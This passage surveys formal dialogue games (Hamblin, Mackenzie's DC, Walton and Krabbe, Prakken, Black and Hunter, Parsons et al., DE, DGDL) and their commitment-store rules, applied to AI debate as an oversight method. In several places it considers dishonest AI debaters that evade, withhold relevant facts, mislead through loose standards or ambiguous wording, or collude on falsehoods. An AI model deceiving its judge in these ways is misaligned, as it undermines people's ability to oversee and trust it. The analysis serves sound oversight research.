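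Under DC, the evasive debaters in OpenAI's 2019 experiments would have become committed to every claim they did not challenge, which would have made evasion harder. The rule could also hurt an honest debater, who might have to use its turns to challenge an opponent's minor falsehoods and keep them out of its store. DC limits how quickly an opponent can introduce such falsehoods by allowing only one move per turn.

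DC also records challenges. When Bob asks Wilma "why p?", the challenge goes into Bob's store and p goes into Wilma's. While Bob's challenge stands, Wilma can't assert p. If she supports p with q and Bob then asks "why q?", she can't argue in a circle by supporting q with p.

A player can make a resolution demand in two situations:

- The other player's commitments are immediately inconsistent. That player must then retract one of the statements responsible.
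- The other player challenges a statement that their own commitments immediately imply. That player must then either assert the statement or retract one of the commitments that imply it.

"Immediately" here means in one step of inference. Suppose a store contains p, "if p, then q" and "if q, then r". Then q is an immediate consequence, but r is not, because reaching it takes a second step. Mackenzie's restriction allows for real speakers' limited time and ability to reason.

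DC's weakness is its lack of focus. It has no outcome rules and no rule for when a dialogue ends. Players must reply to questions, challenges and resolution demands, but they can otherwise exchange unrelated claims for as long as they like.

### Walton and Krabbe's permissive and rigorous games

Walton and Krabbe combine Hamblin's permissive style of dialogue with the stricter games of the logician Paul Lorenzen. Their permissive persuasion dialogue (PPD) lets speakers explore a disagreement and change their minds. Their rigorous persuasion dialogue (RPD) tests what follows from commitments a speaker already has.

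PPD separates assertions from concessions. A speaker has to defend an assertion if challenged, whereas a concession only allows the other side to use the statement in an argument. In the bridge debate, A concedes that the load tests left out heavy lorries. B can use that in an argument but can't demand that A prove it. If A later uses the same statement to support its own argument, the statement becomes an assertion that A has to defend if challenged.

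In PPD, each player must respond to every claim and argument in the other's last turn. For each argument, the player must concede or challenge every premise, including the unstated premise that links the reasons to the conclusion. In Prakken's example, Paul argues that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has an airbag, so she must challenge the unstated premise "if it has an airbag, it is safe" to avoid having to accept that the car is safe.

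The same example shows a general rule of PPD. If a speaker's commitments logically imply something the other side has asserted, the speaker must either concede it or retract one of the commitments that imply it. PPD also has a resolution demand for inconsistent commitments.

Retraction in PPD has consequences. A speaker can't retract a statement that their remaining commitments still imply, and one retraction may force others. Krabbe describes two such adjustments:

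- Internal adjustment applies to a speaker's own arguments. Peter says that the fine skating weather will hold, because John says the almanac says so. When Olga questions the almanac, Peter drops it and turns to the weather reports. He then also loses the premise about what John said, because it was useful only together with the almanac. Olga would be wasting her time if she went on to question whether John is reliable.
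- External adjustment applies to the other side's arguments. If Olga has accepted all the premises of Peter's argument but won't accept its conclusion, she has to retract at least one premise. If Peter had supported that premise with further reasons, she has to reject at least one of those as well, and so on down.

Chris Reed, commenting on Krabbe's paper, pointed out that internal adjustment makes sense only for reasons that depend on each other. A speaker who gives two independent reasons and drops one should be able to keep the other. This would matter in AI debate, because a rule that also removed the independent reason would penalize a debater for withdrawing a single bad argument.

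Krabbe also sorts concessions by how easily a speaker can withdraw them. A speaker can withdraw a free concession without explaining why, but needs a reason to withdraw a presumption. A speaker can't withdraw a fixed concession during the dialogue.

Some fixed concessions start out as dark-side commitments, which a speaker brings to the dialogue without having stated them there, and perhaps without being aware of them. The other side can only infer them from the speaker's background and behaviour, including things said elsewhere. Suppose Olga asks why she should trust the almanac, and Peter reminds her that she has always said she trusted it completely. If she admits this, her trust becomes a fixed concession for the rest of the dialogue.

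Dark-side commitments would let a debater appeal to things its opponent plainly accepts but has never said in the debate. Prakken leaves them out of his analysis because they are hard to program. They also make it impossible to tell from the transcript alone which moves are legal. For an AI debater, the nearest practical substitute may be the answers its copies give under cross-examination, which are recorded.

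RPD is useful when the speakers disagree about what someone is already committed to. Suppose Y thinks that X's position implies p, but X won't concede p. Walton and Krabbe propose a combined system in which Y can demand a rigorous dialogue on that point alone. During it, the players may retract only what is needed to end it. If Y wins, X must concede p. To withdraw p later, X must also give up at least one of the commitments that Y used to win. If Y loses, the permissive dialogue resumes where it stopped.

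This arrangement would suit a judge with limited time. The opponent picks one consequence of a debater's position and the two sides argue over it step by step, so nobody has to work out all the consequences.

### Prakken's replies and sticky commitments

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) defines a game in which every move after the first must reply to a particular earlier move by the other player, either attacking it or surrendering to it. Asking "why φ?" attacks the claim φ, and conceding φ surrenders to it. PERSUASIO, a more recent system for language models, uses Prakken's rules.

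This structure shows at any point which player is ahead. A move is "in" if the other side has surrendered to it, or if every attack on it is "out". It is "out" if the other side has an attack on it that is "in". A move that nobody has answered is therefore "in". The player defending the main claim is currently winning if the opening move is "in". A player can lose by leaving an attack unanswered, even though silence adds nothing to that player's store.

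Stricter versions of the game allow only relevant moves, which are roughly those that could change who is winning. This rule prevents digressions, but a player can still stall by challenging every new premise. Prakken suggests that a third party could then reverse the burden of proof, so that the challenger has to argue against the premise. The judge in an AI debate could do this.

Players can retract a statement only in reply to a challenge, which is why Prakken calls commitments "sticky". Nobody can challenge a concession, because conceding ends that line of argument. A player who has conceded a statement without also using it as a claim or a reason therefore cannot take it back.

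In the basic game, commitments don't restrict what a player can say. Prakken considers two optional rules that would change this:

- The consistency rule forbids any move that would make the speaker's own store inconsistent.
- The challenge rule forbids a speaker to challenge anything that their own store implies.

These rules can stop a player from making a winning argument. Suppose a speaker supports a claim with s, later replaces s with a different reason, and then needs not-s to answer an objection. The consistency rule forbids this because s is still in the store. In the stricter versions of the game, the speaker can't retract s either, because retracting it wouldn't change who is winning. Prakken uses a case like this to show that a player may have no winning strategy even when the information presented in the dialogue supports their claim. An honest debater that had changed its mind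 about a minor point could lose in the same way.

Another option is to allow inconsistency and let the opponent exploit it. Prakken adds a reply called *eo ipso*, meaning roughly "you said it yourself". If a speaker asks why φ is true, and φ follows from that speaker's own commitments, the other player can answer with those commitments. The speaker can counter this reply only by showing that at least one of those commitments is no longer in the store.

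The reply structure is poorly suited to one common way of exposing inconsistency. In a courtroom example from Prakken's 2006 review, a witness says that the suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student and whether that day was during the summer holiday, and he says yes to both. The prosecutor then asks, "Aren't all students away during the summer holiday?" The first two questions don't appear to attack anything, and they work because the witness can't see their purpose. Mackenzie's and Walton and Krabbe's games allow such questions, but they also allow irrelevant ones.

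### The rules compared

The table below omits RPD because, in the combined system, RPD tests a position that a player has already built up under PPD. The last column describes Prakken's game without the optional rules, except where noted.

| Question | Hamblin | Mackenzie (DC) | Walton and Krabbe (PPD) | Prakken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What enters a store, and whose? | Assertions, concessions, and links from reasons to claims; the speaker's | Claims and links; both players'. Challenges also go on record | Opening assertions and concessions, reasons, links, and later concessions; the speaker's | Claims, concessions, reasons and conclusions; the speaker's |
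| Does silence count as assent? | No, on Walton's account | Yes, until the hearer challenges the claim | No; players must answer every claim and argument | No, but an unanswered move stands |
| When can a speaker retract? | At any time | Freely, except that a hearer must challenge a claim to drop it | Usually, but other retractions may have to follow; never for fixed concessions | Only in reply to a challenge |
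| Must a store stay consistent? | Only after a demand | Only after a demand | Only after a demand | No; yes under the consistency rule |
| Who can demand resolution? | The other player | The other player | The other player | Nobody, though the other player can use *eo ipso* if the game includes it |
| Do logical consequences count? | Yes, by Hamblin's 1971 definition, if they "clearly" follow; the demand covers only A and not-A | Only immediate ones, when a player demands resolution | Yes, if they match something the other side has asserted | Not in the store itself; the optional rules take them into account |

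### The bridge debate under three sets of rules

At turn 7 of the bridge debate, A claims that the load tests covered every vehicle (C), after conceding that they left out heavy lorries (G) and that such lorries use the bridge (L). A reader can see the conflict, but DC and PPD use propositional logic, which treats G, L and C as three unrelated letters. To find a contradiction, they need a further statement:

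- D: if G and L are true, then C is false.

Neither debater has said this, presumably because it is too obvious. Suppose first that A has accepted D at some earlier point.

Under DC, A's concessions at turn 5 are unnecessary. B claims G and L in separate turns, and both go into A's store unless A challenges them. When A claims C, its store becomes immediately inconsistent if the game counts the inference from G, L and D to not-C as a single step. B can demand resolution at turn 8, and A must then retract G, L, D or C.

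But DC also creates a problem for B. A's claim at turn 3 that the bridge passed every load test puts P and "if P, then R" into B's store as well as A's. If B then asks "why R?" again at turn 6, A can point out that B's own commitments imply R and demand that B resolve this. B should therefore have challenged "if P, then R" first. When A claims C, C enters B's store too, alongside G, L and D. B's commitments now contain the same contradiction as A's, and B needs to challenge C to remove it.

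PPD produces a more natural debate. The two sides open by asserting R and not-R. When A gives P as a reason for R, B accepts P but challenges the unstated premise "if P, then R". A then supports that premise with C, since passing the tests means more if they covered every vehicle. B can't attack C with a counterargument, because PPD doesn't include counterarguments.

B can instead ask A at turn 8 to concede not-C. If A refuses, B can demand a rigorous dialogue about whether G, L and D imply not-C. Once B wins that dialogue, A has to concede not-C, and B can demand that A choose between C and not-C. B could have saved time by using not-C as one of its own reasons for not-R at turn 4. Having accepted G, L and D, A would then have had to concede not-C at turn 5 or retract something. If A conceded not-C and later claimed C, the claim would contradict a single earlier concession, and B could immediately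 demand that A resolve the contradiction.

Under Prakken's rules, B introduces G and L as reasons in a counterargument against reopening the bridge. A concedes both but not the conclusion. B can't ask "why R?" again, because a player may not give the same reply to the same move twice, but A can still offer C as a second answer to the original question. At turn 8, B replies that C is false because G and L are true. If the game includes the challenge rule, A can't ask B to prove G or L, since A has conceded both.

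With the consistency rule, A can't claim C at all. This assumes that G and L rule out C in the game's logic, either because D is one of its rules of inference or because A has accepted D.

| Rules | Can A claim C at turn 7? | When does the conflict come out? | Who must raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC | Yes | Turn 8 | B, with a resolution demand |
| PPD, with a rigorous dialogue if needed | Yes | Turn 8 if A has already conceded not-C; later if not | B, with a question or a resolution demand |
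| Prakken's basic game | Yes | Turn 8 | B, with a counterargument |
| Prakken's game with the consistency rule | No | Turn 7 | Nobody; the rules block the move |

Blocking the move would stop honest debaters as well as dishonest ones. In the earlier example of an open retraction, new tests with 44-tonne lorries gave A a good reason to withdraw G before claiming C. Under Prakken's rules, A can't withdraw G, because A only conceded it, and can't claim C while G is in its store. DC and PPD let A withdraw G openly. For AI debate, a resolution demand therefore seems safer than a ban. B has a strong incentive to make the demand, since the debate is zero-sum, and the judge sees which statement A gives up.

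Suppose that nobody has mentioned D before turn 7. Under DC, B then needs extra moves. It should challenge C at turn 8 to remove C from its own store, hear A's answer, and claim D at turn 10. If A doesn't object to D, B can demand resolution at turn 12. But A can challenge D instead, which keeps it out of A's store. None of A's other commitments imply D, so B can't force A to accept it and has to argue for it. Under PPD, B can treat D as a dark-side commitment. B could ask whether A seriously denies that tests which left out some of the bridge's vehicles failed to cover them all. A judge would need no expertise to see that A can't deny this.

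A person could see the contradiction in this example at once, but the formal systems can't detect it without an added piece of common sense. A language model could supply statements like D, though the debaters might dispute the ones it chose.

### Why stores leave out most consequences

A store is logically closed if it contains everything that follows from the statements in it. If A's store were closed, D, G and L would put not-C on A's list at turn 5 without anyone having to point it out.

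Nobody can write out a closed store in full, because it would be infinite. From P it follows that P or Q, that P or Q or Z, and so on. A program could instead keep the short list and check whether the statements on it can all be true together. The obvious method is to try every combination of true and false, but five separate statements have 32 combinations and 100 have about 10³⁰. Good programs avoid most of this work and handle many large cases quickly, but no known method is fast in every case. If the statements can also use "every" and "some" freely, as full first-order logic allows, no program can give the right answer in every case.

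A debate the size of the bridge example requires very little computation. Translating the debaters' sentences into logic, and adding all the obvious facts like D, would take far more work. Walton and Krabbe deliberately gave PPD an incomplete set of inference rules because no complete logic of natural language exists.

Closure would also be unfair to speakers. Anyone who accepts the basic rules of arithmetic would be committed to the exact number of primes below any limit, however large. A debater who gave the wrong total, even by an honest mistake, would immediately contradict itself, whether or not anyone could yet tell that the total was wrong. Almost every mathematical error would then count as a contradiction, and finding the contradiction would be as hard as answering the original question.

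Designers have therefore looked for something in between, and Prakken's 2006 review describes two legal games that do this. Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game counts only "known" implications, an idea close to Mackenzie's immediate consequence. Arno Lodder's DiaLaw doesn't add consequences to the store, but it sometimes obliges players to make, concede or retract a claim because of what follows from their commitments.

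A test limited to immediate consequences misses any conflict that takes more than one step to find. Suppose A's store contains G, L, C and two further statements in place of D:

- If G and L, then some vehicles that use the bridge were not in the tests.
- If some vehicles that use the bridge were not in the tests, then C is false.

The store is inconsistent, but reaching not-C now takes two steps, so DC gives B no right to demand resolution yet. A statement's wording can have the same effect. "If G, then if L, then not-C" means the same as D, but it also takes two steps to use.

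B can still expose the conflict by claiming the middle statement, that some vehicles were not in the tests. If A says nothing, the statement enters A's store, and the contradiction becomes immediate. If A challenges it, B can demand that A either accept it or retract one of the commitments that immediately imply it. B can repeat this to lead A through a chain of any length, although A may foresee the contradiction and withdraw G along the way.

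Every extra step takes B at least one more turn, so a debate with a fixed number of turns can end before B finishes a long chain. B also has to know the chain, and in an obfuscated argument, where neither debater can locate the flaw, B wouldn't know which statement to claim next.

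## How do inquiry dialogues treat commitments differently?

In a persuasion game, each speaker has to expose the other's contradictions. The speakers in an inquiry dialogue have no rival positions to defend, so both have to sort out any contradiction. *An Inquiry Dialogue System* (Black and Hunter, 2009) starts from Walton and Krabbe's description, in which an inquiry begins in "general ignorance" and aims at the "growth of knowledge and agreement", and each participant tries to "find a 'proof' or destroy one".

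In an inquiry, the commitment store is a pool of evidence, whereas in a persuasion dialogue it lists the positions a speaker has to answer for. Speakers in an inquiry usually can't withdraw commitments, so the store only grows. A proof rests on its earlier steps, and if speakers could withdraw one, they would have to recheck everything that depends on it. They also have less reason to withdraw anything, because nobody loses when a statement turns out to be wrong. In Black and Hunter's system, a mistaken statement stays in the store and the speakers add a stronger argument against it.

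### Black and Hunter's system

The system has two software agents, each with a private set of beliefs. A belief is either a fact or an if-then rule, with a number rating its reliability (1 is best). Black and Hunter designed the system with medicine in mind, where knowledge from an established guideline might rank above the result of a small trial. An agent's beliefs may contradict each other. An argument is a consistent set of beliefs that leads to a conclusion and contains only the beliefs needed to reach it.

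The agents take turns and have three moves:

- *Open* starts a dialogue on a topic, sometimes inside another dialogue.
- *Assert* puts forward an argument. All the beliefs in the argument go into the speaker's store, and no other move changes a store.
- *Close* proposes an end to the current dialogue, which ends only if the other agent closes on the next turn.

An agent can also build arguments from beliefs in the other agent's store. Those beliefs then enter its own store, so the system needs no separate move for conceding.

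In an argument inquiry, the agents try to build an argument that neither could build alone. An agent that knows a rule leading to the desired conclusion opens a dialogue on that rule. The rule's conditions and conclusion go onto a fixed list called the query store, and both agents look for arguments for each item. They can open further argument inquiries along the way. The outcome is every argument for a listed item that can be built from the two commitment stores combined. AI debate could use a query store to show the judge which claims still lack support, which would have helped with the evasive debaters in OpenAI's 2019 experiments.

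A warrant inquiry tests whether an argument survives the arguments against it. The first argument for the topic becomes the root of a tree. Arguments that defeat it become branches, arguments that defeat those become further branches, and so on. An argument is only as reliable as its least reliable belief, and it defeats another argument if it is at least as reliable as the part of that argument it attacks. The root is undefeated if every argument against it ends up defeated. Once the tree has a root, agents may assert only arguments that change the tree, which keeps them on topic.

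Black and Hunter give a simplified medical example. A patient's agent knows that the patient is pregnant and has breast pain that doesn't follow her menstrual cycle. A surgeon's agent has one rule in favour of a mammogram for such pain (reliability 3) and one rule against a mammogram in pregnancy (reliability 1, where lower numbers are more reliable). The surgeon's agent opens an argument inquiry on the first rule, learns about the pain, and argues for a mammogram. The same agent then opens another inquiry on the second rule, learns about the pregnancy, and argues against a mammogram. The second argument has reliability 2, because the agents rate the fact of the pregnancy at 2, so it defeats the first.

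In a more abstract example, one agent argues for a statement b and, on its next turn, against it. The other agent uses a fact d in an argument and then asserts not-d, which it considers more reliable than d. Its store now contains both d and not-d. A consistency checker would flag the contradiction, but the agent has only laid out conflicting evidence so that the tree can resolve the conflict.

### What the proofs guarantee

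The protocol determines which moves are legal, and a separate strategy picks one of them. Under Black and Hunter's exhaustive strategy, an agent asserts an argument if it can build one from its own beliefs and the other agent's store. If it can't, it opens an argument inquiry on a rule it believes. It makes a close move only when neither of these is available. The agents therefore can't invent facts or withhold an argument that bears on the topic.

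Black and Hunter compare the result with what a single agent would conclude if it held both sets of beliefs. An argument inquiry is sound if that agent could build every argument in the outcome, and complete if the outcome leaves out none of the arguments it could build for items in the query store. For warrant inquiries, they prove that

T(r, CS₁ ∪ CS₂) = T(r, Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂),

where r is the root argument, CS₁ and CS₂ are the final commitment stores, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the agents' beliefs, and T is the tree that results. The stores contain only things the agents believe, so the left-hand tree has nothing extra in it. An agent closes only when it has no relevant move left, so the tree has nothing missing either. The dialogue always ends, because each agent has a finite number of beliefs and can't repeat a move.

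These results hold only if both agents follow the strategy and neither changes its beliefs during the dialogue. The comparison also treats the agents as equally expert. Black and Hunter point out that when a medical student and a consultant discuss a diagnosis, the consultant's view alone might be a better standard. The outcome can also be wrong if the agents' combined beliefs are wrong.

The main difficulty for oversight is that honesty is part of the strategy. Anyone can check whether the agents follow the protocol, because it refers only to public moves, but whether they follow the strategy depends on their private beliefs.

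### What agents may assert and accept

Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, study agents that have different standards for what they say and believe, and that can assert, accept, question and challenge statements. Whatever an agent asserts or accepts goes into its store, and no move removes it. Bodenstaff, Prakken and Vreeswijk, in *On Formalising Dialogue Systems for Argumentation in Event Calculus*, compare these moves with Prakken's and list retraction only for Prakken's game. Parsons and colleagues also use the same moves for persuasion, so stores that only grow are not unique to inquiry.

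In their simplest inquiry protocol, two agents look for a proof of p by working backwards:

1. A asserts a rule of the form "if q, then p".
2. B accepts the rule or challenges it. If B challenges it, A gives reasons, and B accepts or challenges each of those.
3. B asserts q, or a rule of the form "if r, then q", and A tests it in the same way.
4. The agents carry on like this until their stores contain an argument for p that both can accept, or until one of them can't continue.

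This protocol can miss a proof. Suppose A knows "if q, then p" and "if r, then p", while B knows r. If A starts with the first rule, B has nothing to add and the dialogue fails, even though r and the second rule prove p. A revised protocol lets agents assert several rules at once and pass when they have nothing to say. It can still miss a proof, because an agent can add only to what the other has just said, so a failed inquiry under either protocol doesn't show that no proof exists.

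Parsons and colleagues call an agent's standards its attitudes. There are three for asserting a statement p and three for accepting it:

| What the agent requires | Attitude when asserting | Attitude when accepting |
|---|---|---|
| An argument for p | Confident | Credulous |
| An argument for p, and no stronger argument for not-p | Careful | Cautious |
| An argument for p that survives all the counterarguments the agent knows of | Thoughtful | Skeptical |

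An agent can have a lower standard for asserting than for accepting. Suppose an agent has a weak argument for p and a stronger one for not-p. If it is confident when asserting but cautious when accepting, it can assert p even though it wouldn't accept p. Parsons and colleagues say that one agent misleads another if it convinces the other of something it would not accept itself. A credulous agent is easy to mislead because it accepts any statement backed by an argument, even when it has better reasons to believe the opposite.

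High standards on both sides help, because if both agents are thoughtful and skeptical, one can convince the other of p only if both find p acceptable by the end of the dialogue. But a skeptical agent can only test an argument against what it knows. Parsons and colleagues note that this matters especially in inquiry, because whoever starts an inquiry lacks the relevant information by definition. The judge of an AI debate is in the same position and, however skeptical, needs the opposing debater to supply the counterarguments.

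High standards also take a lot of computation to meet. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002), in *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues*, show that even checking whether an agent has any argument for a conclusion is, in the worst case, probably harder than the problems in NP. A thoughtful agent must also look for counterarguments. An honest debater with limited time may therefore assert things it would have rejected after a full check.

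### An inquiry game for medical experts

*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents an inquiry game for specialists who have to agree on a recommendation. The game's requirements come from 14 publications on how medical experts communicate, many of them about meetings where hospital specialists discuss cancer cases. The players can be people, software agents or both. The game keeps a commitment store for each expert and a shared store for what the experts have agreed on.

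It also has three kinds of request, whereas many games have only "why?". An expert can ask for an explanation of something they accept but don't understand, a justification of something they don't accept, or a clarification of a term. Requests for clarification would be useful in AI debate, where dishonest debaters exploit words with several meanings.

In an invented example, one doctor diagnoses depression and another suggests an underactive thyroid. After hearing the second doctor's reasons, the first says "You might be right" and proposes three hormone tests. The second agrees to two of them and to a blood count suggested by a third doctor, then proposes to end the discussion. The first doctor objects that nobody has dealt with the remaining hormone test, and drops it only after hearing why the second thinks it unnecessary.

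A shared store makes it easy to see what the doctors have settled, and the individual stores show who still wants the extra test. "You might be right" is harder to record, because it could mean that the first doctor has given up the diagnosis of depression or only that they are less sure of it. Colleagues can leave that vague, but a debater could use the same phrase to avoid conceding.

Shaheen and colleagues built a prototype and ran a user study, which found that the game met medical experts' needs for collaboration. The study tested the game against their list of requirements, so it doesn't show whether the game leads to better diagnoses. It also doesn't show how the game would work if one expert wanted to deceive the others.

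### Inquiry and persuasion compared

The table compares typical persuasion games with Black and Hunter's form of inquiry.

| Question | Persuasion | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| What is the goal? | To win the other speaker over | To find out together whether a statement can be proved |
| Do the rules assume honesty? | No | The protocol doesn't, but the proofs about its outcome do |
| Can speakers retract statements? | Usually, with restrictions | No |
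| Who benefits from a contradiction? | The opponent of the speaker who made it | Both speakers, since it shows them where their evidence conflicts |
| What does the outcome prove? | That one side's case held up against the arguments the other side made | What the speakers' combined beliefs support |

The legal moves in inquiry and persuasion dialogues can be almost the same. Black and Hunter observe that Prakken's persuasion dialogues are very similar to their warrant inquiries, since both build a structure of arguments and counterarguments. They think the difference is in how agents choose among the legal moves. Agents in an inquiry put forward everything relevant, while a persuader may hold back whatever would hurt its case. *Inquiry dialogues inside a framework for persuasion*, a thesis from Utrecht University, supports this view. It rebuilds Black and Hunter's system inside Prakken's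 framework and concludes that, with a few changes, each system can express both types of dialogue.

Giving AI debaters the rules of an inquiry would therefore not be enough to make them inquire. They would also need a reason to use the rules for that purpose.

### The bridge debate as an inquiry

To turn the bridge debate into an inquiry, suppose that A and B are honest and each knows some of the facts. A knows that the bridge passed every load test (P) and that the tests left out heavy lorries (G). A also believes, from a press release, that the tests covered every vehicle that uses the bridge (C), and rates this belief 3 for reliability. A also has rule E: if P and C are true, the bridge can reopen to all traffic (R). B knows that heavy lorries use the bridge (L) and has rule D: if G and L are true, C is false. Both agents rate everything except C at 1. Black and Hunter's rules then allow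 the following dialogue.

| Turn | Move | A's store afterwards | B's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A opens a warrant inquiry on R | empty | empty |
| 2 | B has nothing to add and closes | empty | empty |
| 3 | A asserts R, because of P, C and E | P, C, E | empty |
| 4 | B opens an argument inquiry on D; the query store lists G, L and not-C | P, C, E | empty |
| 5 | A asserts G | P, C, E, G | empty |
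| 6 | B asserts L | P, C, E, G | L |
| 7 | A has nothing to add and closes | P, C, E, G | L |
| 8 | B asserts not-C, because of G, L and D | P, C, E, G | L, G, D |
| 9–12 | Both close the argument inquiry, then the warrant inquiry | P, C, E, G | L, G, D |

B's argument against C is more reliable than C itself, so A's argument for reopening the bridge is defeated. In the debate, A used C only as a last resort, but in the inquiry A includes it in its first argument and later supplies half of the case against it. C stays in A's commitment store, and A is not penalized for having believed it.

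Neither store is inconsistent on its own. A's contains C and G, which are compatible, and B's doesn't contain C. The contradiction appears only when the two stores are combined, so a program that checked each speaker separately would miss it.

C comes out early because Black and Hunter's agents have to state every premise an argument needs. *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System* (Black and Hunter, 2008) points out that people usually leave out premises they expect their listeners to share. In the original debate, A at first gave only P as its reason for R, and C came out only when B asked again.

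Suppose A dishonestly withholds G at turn 5. If B doesn't know G, it can't build the argument against C, and the inquiry ends with A's argument for R undefeated. Both stores are consistent and every move was legal, so nothing in the record shows that A left something out. A could also state G but rate it as less reliable than C, which would make B's argument against C too weak to defeat it.

### Which type fits AI debate?

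AI debaters compete, so persuasion rules suit their incentives better than inquiry rules do. A debater that wants R to win has no reason to volunteer G. Persuasion rules don't require it to, and B gains by using the questions and demands those rules allow.

The judge, however, wants the answer that the debaters' combined knowledge best supports, which is what an inquiry is meant to produce. Competition can produce something close to this when both debaters know the same facts, since each will bring up the facts that help its side. It is plausible that they know the same facts if they are copies of one model, but less so if one has seen documents that the other has not. If only A knows G, B has to think to ask about heavy lorries, and A has to answer truthfully.

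Rewarding both debaters for reaching a joint answer would change the incentives, but Irving and colleagues object that the two could agree on falsehoods. Under inquiry rules, such an agreement would look like a success.

A design that mixes inquiry with persuasion might do better. Shaheen and colleagues describe two earlier systems that do this. Bex and others combined the two for criminal investigators, each of whom argues for a preferred explanation of the evidence. Black and Atkinson had agents use inquiry to settle what to believe and persuasion to settle what to do.

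An AI debate could begin with a short inquiry in which the debaters agree on a list of facts. These would go into both stores, and neither debater could retract them during the dispute. If A and B had agreed on G, L and D at the start, A's claim of C at turn 7 would contradict the list, and A couldn't remove the contradiction by withdrawing G. The judge could check new claims against a few settled statements instead of a long transcript. Debaters would also have to take a position before they knew which facts would matter, which is partly why cross-examination is useful.

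This design is much less useful if one debater is dishonest. A could refuse to agree to G, or pretend to be unsure about it, and accept only facts that don't hurt its case. The list would then be accurate but of little use. A could also propose an ambiguous statement, such as that the bridge passed every load test, and switch to the false reading once B could no longer withdraw its agreement.

Fixed facts can also hurt an honest debater. If B agreed to something by mistake, or if new tests with heavier lorries made G out of date, the rules would hold both sides to a false statement. The judge might not notice, because neither debater could dispute it. A safer version would let a debater reopen an agreed fact by giving a reason the judge can assess, and would show the judge which proposed facts each debater refused to accept. If A won't say whether the tests included heavy lorries, the judge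 can see that the point is unsettled before A argues from C.

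## What software runs formal dialogue games?

Since at least the 1990s, researchers have written programs that run formal dialogue games. Updating the commitment stores is easy, because effect rules only add or remove statements. Testing a store for conflict is harder, and a program can do it only with statements that someone has already put into a form it can process. Before language models, users therefore chose their moves from menus, wrote in a formal notation, or typed text that the program stored without interpreting.

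### Legal systems

Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game, published in 1994, models the stage of a civil lawsuit in which the parties set out their claims and find out what they disagree about. Each side can concede, deny or argue against the other's statements, and the game produces a list of issues for the trial. Arno Lodder's DiaLaw was the subject of a 1998 doctoral thesis. It lets two players claim, question, accept and withdraw statements until one of them accepts or withdraws the main claim.

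Players in both games write their statements in formal logic, so the program can work out some of what follows from a player's commitments. Gordon tested the Pleadings Game on examples from Article Nine of the US Uniform Commercial Code, which covers loans secured on property. These tests show that the rules can represent a legal dispute, but not that lawyers or judges would catch more contradictions with the program's help.

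Formal logic also makes for unnatural arguments. In *A method for the computational modelling of dialectical argument with dialogue games*, Bench-Capon, Geldard and Leng (2000) specified Mackenzie's DC precisely enough to program, but found its dialogues too stilted to model realistic ones. Their own Toulmin Dialogue Game has more kinds of question, such as "So?", which asks what links the evidence to the claim, and "Presupposing?", which asks for a premise the other side has taken for granted. In the bridge debate, B could have used "Presupposing?" right after turn 3 to make A say whether the load tests covered every vehicle. A would then have had to take a position on C before hearing about heavy lorries.

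*A Computer Supported Environment for the Teaching of Legal Argument*, by Bench-Capon, Leng and Stanford, describes a system for law students to practise arguing under the rules of a dialogue game.

### The DE debating system

Yuan, Moore and Grierson developed DE, a revised version of DC, for a program that debates capital punishment with students. The computer takes whichever side the student rejects. *Assessing debate strategies via computational agents* describes the program and several tests of it.

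The student picks a move type from a menu that shows only the legal ones, then picks a statement. Statements for challenges and resolution demands come from the computer's commitment store, those for retractions come from the student's own store, and those for assertions and questions come from a fixed list. The student can tick a box to join two statements into a conditional.

Each store has one list of the player's assertions and another of the player's concessions, which in DE are statements by the other player that this player has not objected to. An asterisk marks the concessions on screen. Players can challenge only the other player's assertions.

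One of DE's effect rules can hide a contradiction. When a player asserts a statement, the program deletes the opposite statement from that player's concessions. Suppose B says that the load tests did not cover every vehicle (not-C), and A does not object, so the program adds not-C to A's concessions. If A later asserts C, the program deletes not-C, and B can no longer demand that A choose between the two. If A had instead said not-C in answer to a direct question, it would count as an assertion. Both statements would then stay in A's store, and B could make the demand.

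The deletion is fair to a player who overlooked something, since silence is a weak form of agreement. But it removes the evidence that the player changed position. A store for AI debate would need to show the judge what the program had deleted and when.

The computer checks the student's store for commitments that are immediately inconsistent and for a refusal to accept their immediate consequences. These are the same two kinds of conflict that allow a resolution demand in DC. If the student finds both a statement and its negation in the computer's store, the computer retracts whichever has less support there.

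The developers call the computer "partially honest". Its knowledge base contains arguments for both sides, and it may defend its assigned side even when it has more reasons for the other. It is meant to be honest only about what is in the public stores. An AI debater could likewise have an accurate store while defending an answer it has good reason to think is wrong.

The first test consisted of three debates between software agents. The agents that followed the DE strategy had to respond to 133 moves: 74 assertions, 37 questions, 11 challenges and 11 retractions. There were no resolution demands, so the test did not cover how the program behaves when an opponent points out a contradiction.

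Ten students at the University of Akureyri in Iceland then debated the computer for 15 or 20 minutes each. In 462 turns, the students broke the rules nine times. Two of them conceded, and the other eight debates ended in stalemate. All ten students thought the program was a worthy opponent.

Three usability experts also tried the system. One thought the computer had agreed to a series of statements that should have changed its position, yet "it seemed to hold these incompatible ideas, without difficulty". The developers explained that the computer had no rule for conceding voluntarily, and gave up its main claim only if the user asked whether it still held that claim. The commitment store could therefore be accurate without affecting what the computer argued next.

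Most of the students watched the transcript rather than the commitment stores, which were in separate windows, and some didn't understand the asterisks. The developers began a redesign that put the stores in the panel where users choose their moves. The students' behavior is only weak evidence about judges, who may pay more attention to a store than students who are busy debating. Still, people won't necessarily use a store just because it is on the screen.

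### A language for writing the rules

DE's rules are built into the program, so the program is hard to reuse for other games. Yuan, Manandhar and Wells say that industry has made little use of dialogue games, partly because developers lack tools for building and testing them.

In *A domain specific language for describing diverse systems of dialogue*, Wells and Reed (2012) tried to solve this problem by separating the rules from the software. Their Dialogue Game Description Language (DGDL) is a small computer language for writing game rules. A DGDL file lists the players, the order of turns and the stores, then gives the conditions and effects of each move. Wells and Reed rewrote nine existing games in DGDL, including Hamblin's game, DC, and PPD₀, which is Walton and Krabbe's example of a permissive persuasion dialogue.

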